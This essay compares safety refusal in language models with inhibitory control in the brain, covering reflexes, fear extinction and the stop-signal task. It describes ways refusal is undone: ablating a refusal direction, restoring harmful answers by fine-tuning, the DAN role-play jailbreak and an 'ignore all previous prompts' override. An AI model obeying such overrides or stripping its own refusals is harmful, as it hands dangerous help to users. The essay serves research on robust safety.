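# Safety behaviour as inhibitory control in language models, and when it fails

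## Trained refusal and the comparison with inhibition in the brain

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies that turn these models into chatbots also train them to refuse some requests, such as those for a nerve gas recipe. In psychology and neuroscience, inhibitory control means holding back a response that would otherwise occur, as when a dieter leaves cake on the plate. Refusal can be compared to inhibitory control because a model that refuses a request can often still produce the answer. Its safe behaviour may then depend on something that holds the answer back, and neurologists have well over a century of records on how people and animals behave when such a mechanism fails.

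### How a model learns to refuse

Developers make a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model works through a very large amount of text and at each point predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, chemistry, programming and much that is offensive, because all of these help to predict text. It is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions.

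Post-training is the later training that shapes the base model's conduct. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages tune it to human or AI preferences, for example by training it to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The model learns to refuse from examples in which a harmful request gets a polite refusal, and from answer pairs that rank a refusal above a helpful reply.

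The open Olmo 3 models are a good example because their developers publish the training recipe and the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on them, divides base-model training into pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts. The post-training stages just described then turn the base model into an assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reuses most of that recipe, with 2.1 million example dialogues and 150 thousand pairs of accepted and rejected answers, on everything from everyday chat to logic puzzles. A safety set called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of the dialogues (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

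Refusal training has a large effect on a model's behaviour. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave harmful requests to twelve released versions of the smaller Olmo 3 model and had another model judge whether each answer gave substantive help. The share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.9% for the finished assistant on one set of requests, SORRY-Bench, and from 35.4% to 9.8% on another, AILuminate. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought the rates down to 3.0% and 4.8%, and preference training then raised them. These unsafe answers are cases of harmful compliance, in which a model gives a harmful answer to a request it was trained to refuse. The opposite error, over-refusal, is refusing a harmless request.

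The base model gave no harmful help about six times in ten, but the judge counted any answer without substantive help as safe, including answers that rambled off the subject. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often the base model refused or how much harmful material it could have produced.

The superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that Laubrock traces to a 2023 paper by Zhou and colleagues, holds that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches it the format and style of a reply. A suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can make a base model behave much like the finished assistant, which supports this view. If the hypothesis also holds for dangerous knowledge, a model that refuses still has all the knowledge the base model had. Laubrock's experiments on six base models and their post-trained versions largely fit the hypothesis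 where the models' internal representation of a text is concerned. They also show that post-training can change the network's computation from its early steps, not only at the last one. The evidence is only indirect here, because the experiments tested judgements about who wrote a text and whether a statement is true, neither of which involves refusal.

### The parts of a model, and two ways to disturb them

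A model processes a prompt in several dozen successive steps, called layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token position. Attention lets the list at one position draw on the lists at earlier positions. Each layer splits this work among several attention heads, which run in parallel and have their own parameters. Researchers use "neuron" more loosely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I Can Debias*, define it as a single row or column in one of the model's tables of parameters, and deactivate it by setting those numbers to zero.

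A list of, say, 4,096 activations also describes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the step from one point to another has a direction. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) summarises, models encode concepts such as sentiment or honesty as directions in this space. Researchers find a candidate direction for refusal by subtraction. They run the model on many harmful and many harmless requests, average the activations for each group, and take the difference:

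r = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests)

Ablation means switching off part of a model, such as a neuron, a head or a direction, to see what depends on it. To ablate a direction r, researchers scale it to length one, giving u, and replace the activations x at each step with x − (u·x)u. This removes the component of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged. Steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, so that x becomes x + ar. The number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the activations in the opposite direction.

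In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed a single direction from the activations of chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. This largely disabled refusal, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal.

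### The prefrontal cortex, lesions and inhibitory control

The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's frontal lobes, just behind the forehead. It receives signals from many other areas of the cortex and, through a relay called the thalamus, from deeper structures that deal with emotion and motivation. It also sends signals back to them. These connections let it favour one action over another according to a goal, which textbooks call top-down or cognitive control. Two structures deep in the brain, the caudate nucleus and the subthalamic nucleus, also help to hold back responses.

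Much of what neurologists know about the functions of such regions comes from lesions, which are areas of tissue damaged by a stroke, tumour, injury or surgery. If damage to one region abolishes an ability and spares another, the first ability needs that region and the second does not. The classic example is language, which Paul Broca's 1861 report linked to lesions by describing a patient who had lost the power of speech. As *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) recounts, people with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar but still understand, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. A lesion can show that a region is necessary for an ability, but not that it is sufficient, and strokes follow blood vessels rather than the borders between functions. Some lesions cause patients to start doing something they did not do before, which invites comparison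 with a chatbot that has stopped refusing.

Psychologists measure inhibitory control with tasks that set a strong habit against an instruction. In the Stroop task, a person sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the ink colour. The habit of reading interferes, making answers slower or wrong. Inhibitory control requires both a tendency to respond and something that opposes it. Someone who leaves a slice of cake because they dislike cake exercises no inhibitory control, although their behaviour looks the same as that of someone resisting the urge to eat it.

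### Gating and removal

A model may refuse because of gating or removal. Gating controls whether a behaviour appears, while the model keeps the ability to produce it. Removal means the model has lost that ability, so taking away the control does not bring the behaviour back.

Suppose two chatbots each receive 100 requests for a way to make a toxic gas, and each refuses 98. The first chatbot's developers trained it on ordinary text, including chemistry, and then taught it to refuse. The second chatbot's developers removed the relevant chemistry from the training text before teaching it the same refusals. If somebody then switches off refusal in both, the first gives working instructions for 90 of the 100 requests. The second answers all 100 fluently, but only two of its answers happen to work.

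Write g for the share of requests that the control stops, and c for the share that the model could answer usefully if nothing stopped it. If the two are independent, which is a simplification, the rate of harmful compliance is

(1 − g) × c

For the first chatbot this is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. For the second it is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. Both look safe, and 100 requests would not be enough to tell them apart reliably. If g is zero, the rates become 90% and 2%. Refusal training that works by gating raises g without changing c, while removal lowers c.

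In real models, it can be hard to tell whether a behaviour has been removed or only inhibited. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted a tiny set of parameters that supported harmful answers. When they also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text, which looks like removal. But training on a few harmful examples largely restored the answers. That training might have lifted a remaining control or taught the models something afresh. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the deletion disrupted the production of harmful answers without erasing the knowledge behind them. Before claiming that a behaviour has been removed, researchers need at least to make a serious attempt to restore it.

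Neuroscientists also use the word "gating", in a narrower sense. The Carney Institute for Brain Science (2024) at Brown University uses it for the input and output gates in a theory that Michael Frank helped establish in 2006. In this theory, circuits between the frontal cortex, the thalamus and the basal ganglia support the gates. The theory is not about safety, and calling a model's refusal "gating" implies nothing about such circuits.

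### Who has drawn the comparison

Kim (2024) makes the comparison most directly in *Nevermind*, a paper on how language models handle conflicting instructions. The paper opens with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an early prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character free of all rules, and Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman whose conduct changed after an iron rod went through his left frontal lobe in 1848. Kim argues that people have harmful thoughts but choose what to say, so the capability for harm is present and a filter modulates it. In Kim's account, Gage lost this filter. Kim concludes that because the brain handles language and moderation in separate places, safeguards for language models should sit outside the model.

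This amounts to gating, but Kim's experiments do not test it. They measure whether models obey an instruction that overrides an earlier one. For example, one prompt tells the model never to output the word "sandwich", and a later one tells it to ignore all previous prompts. Larger models obeyed the override more readily, and the smallest seemed to resist only because they followed instructions poorly. This result fits poorly with the comparison to Gage, since the larger models had suffered no damage and gave way because they followed instructions well. Kim also concedes that DAN arguably "never had a real filter to begin with". The anatomical argument is weak too. Gage's frontal lobes and language areas were parts of the same brain, so his case could support a separate mechanism for restraint, but hardly one outside the system.

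Other researchers also use lesions as a method. Orgad and colleagues liken their deletions to lesion studies. *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) proposes comparing the errors of damaged models with 150 years of clinical observation. Where the errors match, the damaged component probably does related work. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) belongs to the same line of research, as does *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), whose results caution against interpreting a model's lesions like a patient's. It searched for sets of attention heads whose loss imitates Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and the sets it found overlapped far more than expected by chance, with 517 shared heads over 13 comparisons against an expected 165. A lesion found with one speech task also rarely had the same effect on another.

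A third borrowing is conflict monitoring, the theory that competition between incompatible responses signals a need for stronger control. In this theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, plays an important part in detecting the conflict. *PsychoAgent* (2026) builds a memory system for AI agents around this idea, but uses it only as "functional design guidance" and disclaims any anatomical equivalence. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, found that 12 of 13 models, like people, did better on a conflicting Stroop item when the previous item was also conflicting.

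It is easy to read too much into tests of this sort. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) gave language models strings such as XXCXX and asked them to respond only to the middle letter. The models were nearly perfect when all the letters called for the same response, but got 40 to 60% right when the outer letters called for a different one. The paper takes this as a sign that models may have difficulty inhibiting responses. But with two possible responses, 50% is chance, so a model that could not find the middle letter would produce the same pattern even if it had no difficulty with inhibition. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) draws on a different finding from psychology, that people who try to suppress a thought may have it more often.

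*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classes a model's failure to refuse as a "behavioural-control pathology", alongside its tendency to flatter users. The paper compares models with brains "without implying biological equivalence", but calling the failure a pathology still treats trained refusal as the model's natural state of health. A patient with frontal damage had control and lost it, whereas a language model starts out without trained refusal and acquires it in the last stage of training.

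These borrowings (a case history, a method of inference, a theory of one brain region, a diagnosis) are separate, and no established theory unites them. Most come with a disclaimer. The lesion method hardly needs one, because switching off parts to see what stops working is also a sound way to study a car engine. The claim that refusal restrains an answer the model would otherwise give is bolder, because it has implications for when refusal should fail. In people and animals, particular kinds of damage and strain weaken restraint while leaving much else working. If a model's safety is gating, the comparison should suggest which disturbances would undo it.

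## Reflexes and learned fears that are suppressed but not lost

The classic explanation of why brain damage sometimes adds a behaviour comes from the nineteenth-century British neurologist John Hughlings Jackson. He took from the philosopher Herbert Spencer the idea that the nervous system evolved in layers, with newer, more complex levels on top of older, more automatic ones. Disease can reverse this process, and Jackson called the reversal "dissolution" in *The Croonian Lectures on Evolution and Dissolution of the Nervous System* (1884).

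*Neural and Mental Hierarchies* (Wiest, 2012) describes Jackson's theory, in which higher centres inhibit lower ones. Damage to the higher centres therefore has two kinds of effect. Negative symptoms are lost functions, such as movement in a paralysed arm. Positive symptoms are behaviours that appear after the damage, such as an abnormal reflex. Dead tissue cannot produce a behaviour, so positive symptoms must come from healthy lower centres that are no longer inhibited. Neurologists call this release, meaning disinhibition caused by damage to the inhibiting structure. Disinhibition is the broader term for any appearance of a normally suppressed behaviour, whatever the cause.

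The evolutionary part of the theory has held up less well. Its best-known later version is Paul MacLean's "triune brain", which divides the human brain into reptilian, early mammalian and late mammalian parts. Wiest defends it but concedes that critics find it too simple and incompatible with current evolutionary theory. The claim that some brain regions inhibit others doesn't depend on which evolved first, and doctors can test it at the bedside.

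### The grasp reflex

When a finger is pressed into a newborn's palm, the hand closes around it and clings when the finger pulls. *The Grasp Reflex and Moro Reflex in Infants* (Futagi, Toribe and Suzuki, 2012) traces this reflex to the sixteenth week of pregnancy, when ultrasound shows fetuses gripping the umbilical cord. Every healthy infant has it for the first three months. It fades around the time the child starts to use its hands voluntarily, and has usually disappeared by six months of age.

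Infants with anencephaly, who lack cerebral hemispheres, also grasp, so the reflex does not need the hemispheres. One adult patient began to grasp after vascular damage to one hemisphere. When researchers electrically stimulated the nerves at the patient's wrist, the hand responded after 40 milliseconds, too soon for a signal to travel to the cortex and back. This suggests that the reflex runs through the spinal cord.

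Adults with frontal lobe damage sometimes show the grasp reflex seen in infants. In 1927 Adie and Critchley described 13 patients with a tumour or vascular damage in one frontal lobe who had the reflex in the opposite hand, which that lobe controls. Later studies implicated the areas just in front of the primary motor cortex, which help to plan and prepare movements. Most of the fibres from these areas to the spinal cord end on interneurons, cells that link other neurons and adjust spinal reflexes. Futagi and colleagues infer that the maturing cortex suppresses the grasp reflex through this pathway and that a lesion releases it.

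De Renzi and Barbieri's patient counts, which Futagi and colleagues report, suggest that more than one pathway suppresses the grasp reflex. The reflex appeared in 21 of 32 patients with damage to the medial (inner) part of the frontal lobe, and in 8 of 30 with damage to the lateral (outer) part. A few more patients had it after damage deep in the brain that spared the frontal cortex. If one region suppressed the reflex through one pathway, only damage there would release it, and would always do so. But 11 patients with medial damage didn't have the reflex, and some patients with damage elsewhere did. Futagi and colleagues conclude that inhibition travels by several routes, so one can fail while others still work. Lesions also differ in size and severity, though, and some of the 11 may have kept enough of the crucial area to suppress the reflex, so the counts don't settle the matter.

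Brain damage can also abolish a grasp reflex. Futagi and colleagues looked back at 107 infants who developed cerebral palsy with spasticity (abnormally stiff muscles). In early infancy, 73 of them had shown a weak grasp reflex of the foot or none, possibly because overactive opposing muscles kept the toes from curling. So a missing reflex is poor evidence of healthy inhibition.

Stephens-Sarlós and Szabo (2026), in *Primitive reflexes as candidate quantitative readouts of hierarchical inhibitory control*, offer a formula that makes room for both kinds of case:

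R = f(S, T) × (1 − I)

Here R is the strength of the reflex, S the sensory input, T the background excitability of the nervous system and I the combined inhibition from all levels. The formula has the same form as the one for harmful compliance, (1 − g) × c, so a weak reflex can mean strong inhibition or a weak drive. Stephens-Sarlós and Szabo present the formula as an unvalidated heuristic and warn that posture, arousal, attention and the examiner's technique also affect what a doctor sees.

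### From return to survival

Futagi and colleagues take the reappearance of the reflex in adults to suggest that it is "only inhibited, and not lost" after infancy. This inference needs four premises:

1. The person once showed the behaviour.
2. The behaviour then disappeared.
3. It came back after an event that could not have created it.
4. What came back is the old behaviour and not a new one that resembles it.

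If all four hold, whatever produces the behaviour must have survived the years in which nobody saw it.

For the grasp reflex, the first premise is safe. The second, that the reflex was absent before the illness, is usually an assumption because doctors rarely test for it in healthy people, but surveys make the assumption reasonable. The medical reference StatPearls (2026) gives a prevalence of 0.1% in healthy people aged 65 and over, 1.7% in those with mild cognitive impairment and 18.4% in those with dementia. *The grasp reflex in patients with idiopathic normal pressure hydrocephalus* (Liu, Kanno and colleagues, 2024) cites figures of 0 to 5.88% for healthy adults.

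The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A stroke destroys tissue and seems unlikely to create an organised grasp in the spinal cord directly, but surviving nerve cells can form new connections after an injury, so a reflex that appears weeks later might be new. Reversible cases are better evidence that the reflex was already there. StatPearls mentions reports of the reflex in drowsy and semi-comatose patients, whose cortex is only temporarily less active, and drowsiness does not rewire the spinal cord. Liu and colleagues cite two patients with normal pressure hydrocephalus, in which fluid enlarges the cavities of the brain, whose grasp reflexes vanished after doctors drained some of the fluid.

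Liu and colleagues' own data on this disease give little support to the idea that the reflex is reversible. They found the reflex in 74 of 147 patients. Most patients then had surgery to implant a drainage tube, and 72 had their reflex recorded a year later. The number with a positive test fell from 37 to 30, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.265), although the patients' walking and overall symptoms had clearly improved. The reflex weakened in 30 patients, stayed the same in 22 and grew stronger in 20. This doesn't refute reversibility, because years of pressure may leave permanent damage that drainage can't repair.

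As for the fourth premise, the same kind of touch makes the hand close in the same way in adults as in infants, and the 40-millisecond delay is consistent with a spinal circuit. The one difference is that attention affects the reflex in adults. Liu and colleagues gave a hand one point if it grasped only while conversation distracted the patient, two if the patient could let go on request, and three if the patient could not. Most patients could let go, so even a released reflex may remain partly under voluntary control.

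The four premises establish that the circuit survived, but not that the frontal cortex had been inhibiting it, since a lesion might also raise muscle tone or general excitability. Stephens-Sarlós and Szabo cite work in which the grasp reflex faded in young animals as inhibition of the sensory input to their spinal interneurons increased. This is direct evidence of growing inhibition, though in the spinal cord rather than the frontal lobe.

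Neurologists class the grasp reflex as a frontal release sign, together with several other infant reflexes such as sucking. The term implies that a lesion has released the reflex, but it can also appear in healthy adults, which makes it weaker evidence of a lesion. Its return still shows that the circuit has survived, whether or not the adult is healthy.

Most release signs are also a poor guide to where a lesion is. Studies of where the inhibition comes from have given inconsistent results, according to StatPearls, and the candidates include several frontal areas, the parietal lobe and the cerebellum. In De Renzi and Barbieri's patients, the grasp reflex was about two and a half times as common after medial as after lateral frontal damage, so its presence is only modest evidence for medial over lateral damage. A grasp reflex in one hand suggests damage to the opposite frontal lobe, but 51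 of Liu and colleagues' 74 patients had it in both hands, which doesn't point to a specific site.

We can conclude even less when a reflex fails to return. A third of the patients with medial damage did not grasp, but this does not show that the circuits in their spinal cords were gone. The lesion may have spared one of the routes of control, or the examiner may have pressed too lightly. Similarly, one successful attempt to bring back a behaviour that a language model refuses shows that the capability survived, but failed attempts, however many, may only mean that nobody has found the right disturbance.

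### Extinction as learned suppression

Infants stop grasping without being taught, but a language model learns to refuse from examples. A closer parallel is extinction, in which training suppresses a response that earlier training created. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone followed by a mild foot shock, and after a few pairings it freezes at the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone many times without the shock, and the rat gradually stops freezing. Exposure therapy for phobias works similarly, by having patients face what they fear until they learn that nothing bad follows.

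The standard mathematical account of such learning is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which gives the change in the strength of an association after each trial:

change in V = ab(L − V)

V is the strength of the association between tone and shock, and fear is assumed to rise with it. The constants a and b set the speed of learning and depend on how noticeable the tone and the shock are. L is the value V moves towards, which is 1 if the shock comes and 0 if it doesn't. The animal learns from its surprise, L − V, so it learns a lot at first and little once it expects what happens.

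Suppose ab is 0.3 and V starts at 0. The first pairing raises V by 0.3 × (1 − 0), to 0.30. The second raises it by 0.3 × (1 − 0.30), to 0.51, and after five pairings V is 0.83. In extinction L is 0, so each tone without a shock removes 30% of the remaining V. V falls to 0.58, then 0.41, and after ten such trials it is 0.02, almost what it was before the first shock. In this model extinction is unlearning, or removal in the terms used for language models, and the rat should not fear the tone again unless it is retrained.

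Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017), in *The computational nature of memory modification*, call this prediction the rule's main weakness and note that researchers widely accept that it is wrong. The evidence against it is that extinguished fears come back in several ways.

### Four ways in which an extinguished fear returns

Renewal is the return of the response when the animal meets the cue outside the context of extinction. Context means the background of the experiment, such as the shape, smell, lighting and floor of the box. In Huang, Zou and colleagues (2020), *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*, mice received five pairings of tone and shock in one context. Thirty days later they had extinction training in a different context, with 12 tones on each of two days. When the 11 mice in the control group returned to the first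 context the next day, they froze more than at the end of extinction (p = 0.008).

An extinguished fear can return even in a context the animal has never seen. In a design called ABC, animals learn the fear in one context, lose it in a second and show it again in a new third one. Renewal is weakest, and sometimes absent, when animals learn and lose the fear in the same context and only the test takes place elsewhere. Carpenter, Pinaire and Hofmann (2019), in *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, count internal states such as being caffeinated as contexts, and give the example of a patient who loses a fear of public speaking in the therapist's office but finds it again at work. Post-training also takes place in a limited range of conversations, so renewal may have a counterpart in models.

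Spontaneous recovery is the return of the response after time passes without further training. Haubrich, Machado and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions*, taught rats to fear a box, extinguished the fear in one 30-minute session and found little freezing the next day. They then tested separate groups of six to nine rats once more after a further delay. Freezing had not increased after 7 or 14 days, but it had after 21 days (p = 0.013) and 28 days (p = 0.0002). The timing depends on the procedure, and in an earlier experiment by Quirk, fear of a tone increased steadily over delays of 0 to 14 days.

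Reinstatement is the return of the extinguished response after the animal receives the shock again without the cue. Huang and colleagues gave five shocks with no tone to eight mice whose fear of the tone had been extinguished. The next day the mice froze more at the tone than they had at the end of extinction (p = 0.028). The experiment took place in a single context, so some of this freezing may have come from a new fear of the box. In other experiments, shocks reinstated more fear when they were given in the place of the later test than when they were given elsewhere.

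Rapid reacquisition means that an extinguished response needs less training to come back than a new one needs to form. After extinction, Haubrich and colleagues tested 12 rats on consecutive days and ended each test with a weak shock. After one shock, the rats froze significantly more at the next test (p = 0.0002). The experiment had no untrained rats given the same weak shocks, so it shows that the fear came back quickly, but not that it came back faster than a new fear would form. Relearning tests on language models likewise need a comparison model that never had the capability.

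These four phenomena are not equally strong evidence that the original fear survives extinction. In renewal and spontaneous recovery, the animal receives no shock between extinction and the test, so it has no chance to relearn the fear. In reinstatement, it does receive shocks, although they are not paired with the tone. In rapid reacquisition, the animal is trained to fear the tone again, so only the speed of relearning can count as evidence that some of the original learning remained. The brain is undamaged in all four cases, unlike in the patients with frontal lesions, and a new room or a few weeks without shocks can be enough to bring the fear back.

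Learned suppression involves particular brain regions, and damage to them can affect it. Carpenter and colleagues report that, in lesion and recording studies, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, matters for recalling extinction later. It does not seem to matter for learning the fear or for the fading of fear within a session. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, helps bring back the extinction memory in the context where the animal acquired it.

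### What survives extinction

The failure of unlearning does not necessarily refute the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, point out that the rule implies pure unlearning only if the animal learns only about the tone. The original model also included the context as a cue. With several cues present, the animal predicts the shock from the sum of their V values, and each cue's V changes in proportion to the error in that sum.

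In a second example, the tone starts at 0.8, extinction begins in a new box with a V of 0, and ab is 0.3 for both. The first tone without a shock gives an error of −0.8, so the tone and the box each lose 0.24. This leaves the tone at 0.56 and the box at −0.24. Their sum is 0.32, so each loses another 0.096 on the next trial. Both keep falling equally until the tone reaches 0.4 and the box −0.4. The sum is then zero, so the rat expects no shock and learning stops. The box has become a safety signal that cancels the remaining half of the tone's association. If the rat then hears the tone in a third box with a V of 0, its prediction of shock rises to 0.4, an effect called renewal.

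Experiments have confirmed that the extinction context becomes inhibitory in this way, but this inhibition cannot be the whole explanation. In one experiment, animals underwent extinction to two cues, each in its own context. When the experimenters swapped the contexts, fear increased, even though the animals had learned that they were safe in both. The animals must have learned something about the combination of cue and context. Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce this result by adding a separate V for each combination, but the enlarged model also predicts faster extinction after a change of context, for which the evidence is mixed.

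The basic rule needs another addition to explain spontaneous recovery, since it changes nothing while a rat sits in its home cage. Paskewitz and colleagues let negative values of V decay over time and keep positive ones stable, so the safety signal fades and the fear does not. Independent evidence supports this assumption. Hendersen trained animals to fear one cue and to treat another as a sign of safety. Fear of the first cue alone was the same after 35 days as after one day. When both cues appeared together, the animals showed more fear after 35 days, so the safety signal had weakened while the fear had not, which is a problem for anyone who relies on learned suppression.

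Gershman and colleagues explain the return of fear differently. In their theory, the animal tries to infer which hidden cause, or latent cause, produced what it observes. A phase with shocks and a phase without them are so different that the animal infers two causes and keeps a separate association for each. Its fear depends on which cause it believes is active. The theory assumes that the weight of a past trial is inversely proportional to the time since it occurred.

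This is enough to produce spontaneous recovery. If an animal has one day of fear training, one day of extinction with as many trials, and a test the day after that, the weights are 1/2 for the dangerous cause and 1/1 for the safe one. Before it hears the tone, the animal therefore gives danger a probability of one third. If the test comes 30 days after the fear training instead, the weights are 1/30 and 1/29, and the probability of danger rises to 49%. This happens because the safe phase loses the advantage of being recent, and no memory has to decay. The two theories propose different mechanisms, but in both of them at least part of the original association outlasts extinction.

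One of Haubrich and colleagues' experiments gives more direct evidence for two competing memories. They returned rats to the feared box for three minutes and then injected cycloheximide, a drug that blocks the making of new proteins, which memories need in order to last. Among rats that had learned only the fear, those given the drug froze less the next day than those without it (p = 0.01). Among rats that had also undergone extinction, those given the drug froze more (p = 0.001). One would expect this pattern if the drug disrupts whichever memory is dominant at the time.

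Three methods can also make extinction last longer. Haubrich and colleagues took rats whose fear had been extinguished and put them back in the box for three minutes on days 7, 14 and 21. These rats showed no recovery of fear on day 28, while rats that had stayed in their cages did. Extinction in several different contexts reduces renewal. Paskewitz and colleagues propose that each new box takes away the old safety signal that was protecting the remaining fear, so more of the fear is actually unlearned. Making the shocks gradually rarer during extinction, instead of stopping them at once, reduces both spontaneous recovery and reinstatement.

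### Can a fear memory be erased?

Some researchers believe that other procedures can alter the original memory. Gershman and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which an electroconvulsive shock eliminated a day-old fear only if the animal had briefly encountered the feared cue again just before the shock. Later researchers got a similar result by injecting the amygdala, a brain region central to fear, with a drug that blocks protein synthesis shortly after a reminder. The usual explanation, called reconsolidation, is that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again, and an intervention can prevent this. Gershman and colleagues avoid the term because other researchers have repeatedly questioned the theory. They leave open whether such treatments change what a memory contains or only how easily the animal can retrieve it.

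The best-known version uses no drugs. Monfils and colleagues in rats, and Schiller and colleagues in people, presented the feared cue once, waited between ten minutes and an hour, and then began ordinary extinction. Their subjects showed less fear when tested later than those who had extinction alone. This is puzzling because a single cue without a shock is itself an extinction trial, and one more should hardly matter. In the latent cause theory (Monfils co-authored the paper), the reminder makes the animal believe that the old, dangerous cause is active again. The safe trials that follow revise the association for that cause, whereas ordinary extinction would create a new one.

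Stronger and older memories are harder to change in this way. Huang and colleagues found that the reminder failed on 30-day-old fears, since mice that received it before extinction still showed spontaneous recovery a month later. When other mice explored an unfamiliar arena for five minutes, two hours before the reminder, they showed no significant spontaneous recovery (p = 0.58), renewal (p = 0.525) or reinstatement (p = 0.259). Huang and colleagues suggest that the original fear memory is no longer intact in these mice. But the groups had only 9 to 12 mice, so the lack of a significant increase is weak evidence that the fear did not return. Exploration also helped when it took place three hours before the reminder, but it made no difference four hours, one hour or immediately before.

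Studies comparing the reminder procedure with standard extinction have had variable results, according to Carpenter and colleagues. They cite a meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues that found a small-to-moderate benefit in people (g = 0.40, meaning that the group averages differed by 0.4 standard deviations). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the standard group would show more return of fear than one from the reminder group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. A procedure that erased the fear in most people should produce a larger difference, unless the measurements are very noisy. Attempts to use the method in treatment have also had mixed results.

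Even a perfectly reliable effect would leave open whether the fear had been erased. In their reacquisition experiment, Haubrich and colleagues gave 12 other rats sodium butyrate, a drug that enhances memory, straight after a reminder of the extinguished fear. These rats needed three weak shocks before their fear increased significantly, compared with one for the untreated rats. The researchers attribute this to a stronger extinction memory suppressing a fear that was still present. Huang and colleagues' mice similarly did not regain their fear when expected, but there the explanation was a change in the fear memory itself. Tests that only try to bring a fear back cannot separate these explanations. A better test would disrupt the extinction memory, as Haubrich and colleagues did with cycloheximide, in animals whose fear seems to have gone. If the animals then froze at the tone, that would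 show the fear had not been erased.

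## How people stop an action, and what counts as a failure to stop

Extinction suppresses a response over many trials. People can also hold back a single action within a fraction of a second, sometimes after they have begun to prepare it. Psychologists study this ability with two simple tasks.

In the go/no-go task, people respond to some stimuli and withhold the response to others. Swick, Ashley and Turken (2008), in *Left inferior frontal gyrus is critical for response inhibition*, showed a new letter every 1.5 seconds and asked people to press a button for every letter except X. In some blocks, half of the letters were Xs, so pressing did not become much of a habit. In other blocks, only 10% were Xs, and people pressed faster and more often pressed for an X by mistake, which is called a false alarm.

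In the stop-signal task, people press a left or right key to match an arrow. On a minority of trials, ideally about a quarter, a stop signal such as a tone follows the arrow after a short delay, and people must try not to press. Stopping is easy if the tone comes soon after the arrow and nearly impossible if it comes just before the press. The task thus mostly tests whether people can cancel an action already under way, whereas the go/no-go task mostly tests whether they can refrain from starting one.

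### The race model

A successful stop produces no response, so researchers cannot time it directly. Logan and Cowan solved this problem in 1984 with a model that treats each stop trial as a race. The arrow starts a go process, and the tone starts a stop process a little later. The two run independently, and whichever finishes first decides what happens. The person presses the key if

G < D + S

where G is the time the go process takes, D is the delay before the tone, and S is the stop-signal reaction time, which is how long stopping takes once the tone has sounded. G varies from trial to trial. Researchers can measure its distribution on trials without a tone, and they assume that the distribution is the same when a tone follows.

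Suppose a person presses the key on half of the stop trials when the delay is 250 ms. According to the model, these are the trials with the fastest go processes. If half of the person's ordinary responses take less than 450 ms, the stop process must have finished 450 ms after the arrow, because the person would have pressed the key more often if it had finished later. The stop process started at 250 ms, so stopping took 450 − 250 = 200 ms.

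The same method works for other failure rates. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a person with 200 go trials who responds on 45% of stop trials. The matching point is the 90th fastest go response, and subtracting the average delay from that response time gives S. Many experiments lengthen the delay by 50 ms after each successful stop and shorten it by 50 ms after each failure. This keeps the failure rate close to 50% for everyone, so people who stop poorly get shorter delays instead of failing more often.

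The calculation treats S as constant, although a fuller version of the model lets it vary too. *The Stop-Signal Paradigm* (Matzke, Verbruggen and Logan, 2018) derives the testable prediction that responses made despite a stop signal should be faster on average than ordinary responses, because the stop process prevents the slow ones. In an experiment reported in *Attentional spatial cueing of the stop-signal* (Haque, Segreti and colleagues, 2024), ordinary responses took 441 ms on average, and responses on failed stops took 392 ms in one condition and 423 ms in another.

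The weaker assumption is that the go and stop processes are independent. *Stopping eyes and hands* reports evidence that they can influence each other, and Verbruggen and colleagues advise against estimating S when a person's failed stops are slower than their ordinary responses. The model also leaves out the strength of the stop process. *Biophysical modeling of frontocentral ERP generation links circuit-level mechanisms of action-stopping* points out that success depends only on the stop process's timing relative to the go process.

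### Three causes of the same failure rate

A person may fail to stop for any of three reasons. The first is control failure, in which the person recognises the sign that calls for restraint but the suppression is absent, late or too weak. A slow stop process is one example. The second is raised drive, in which the tendency to act has grown too strong for intact control to suppress. In the race model, this corresponds to a faster go process. The third is cue failure, in which the person does not recognise the sign.

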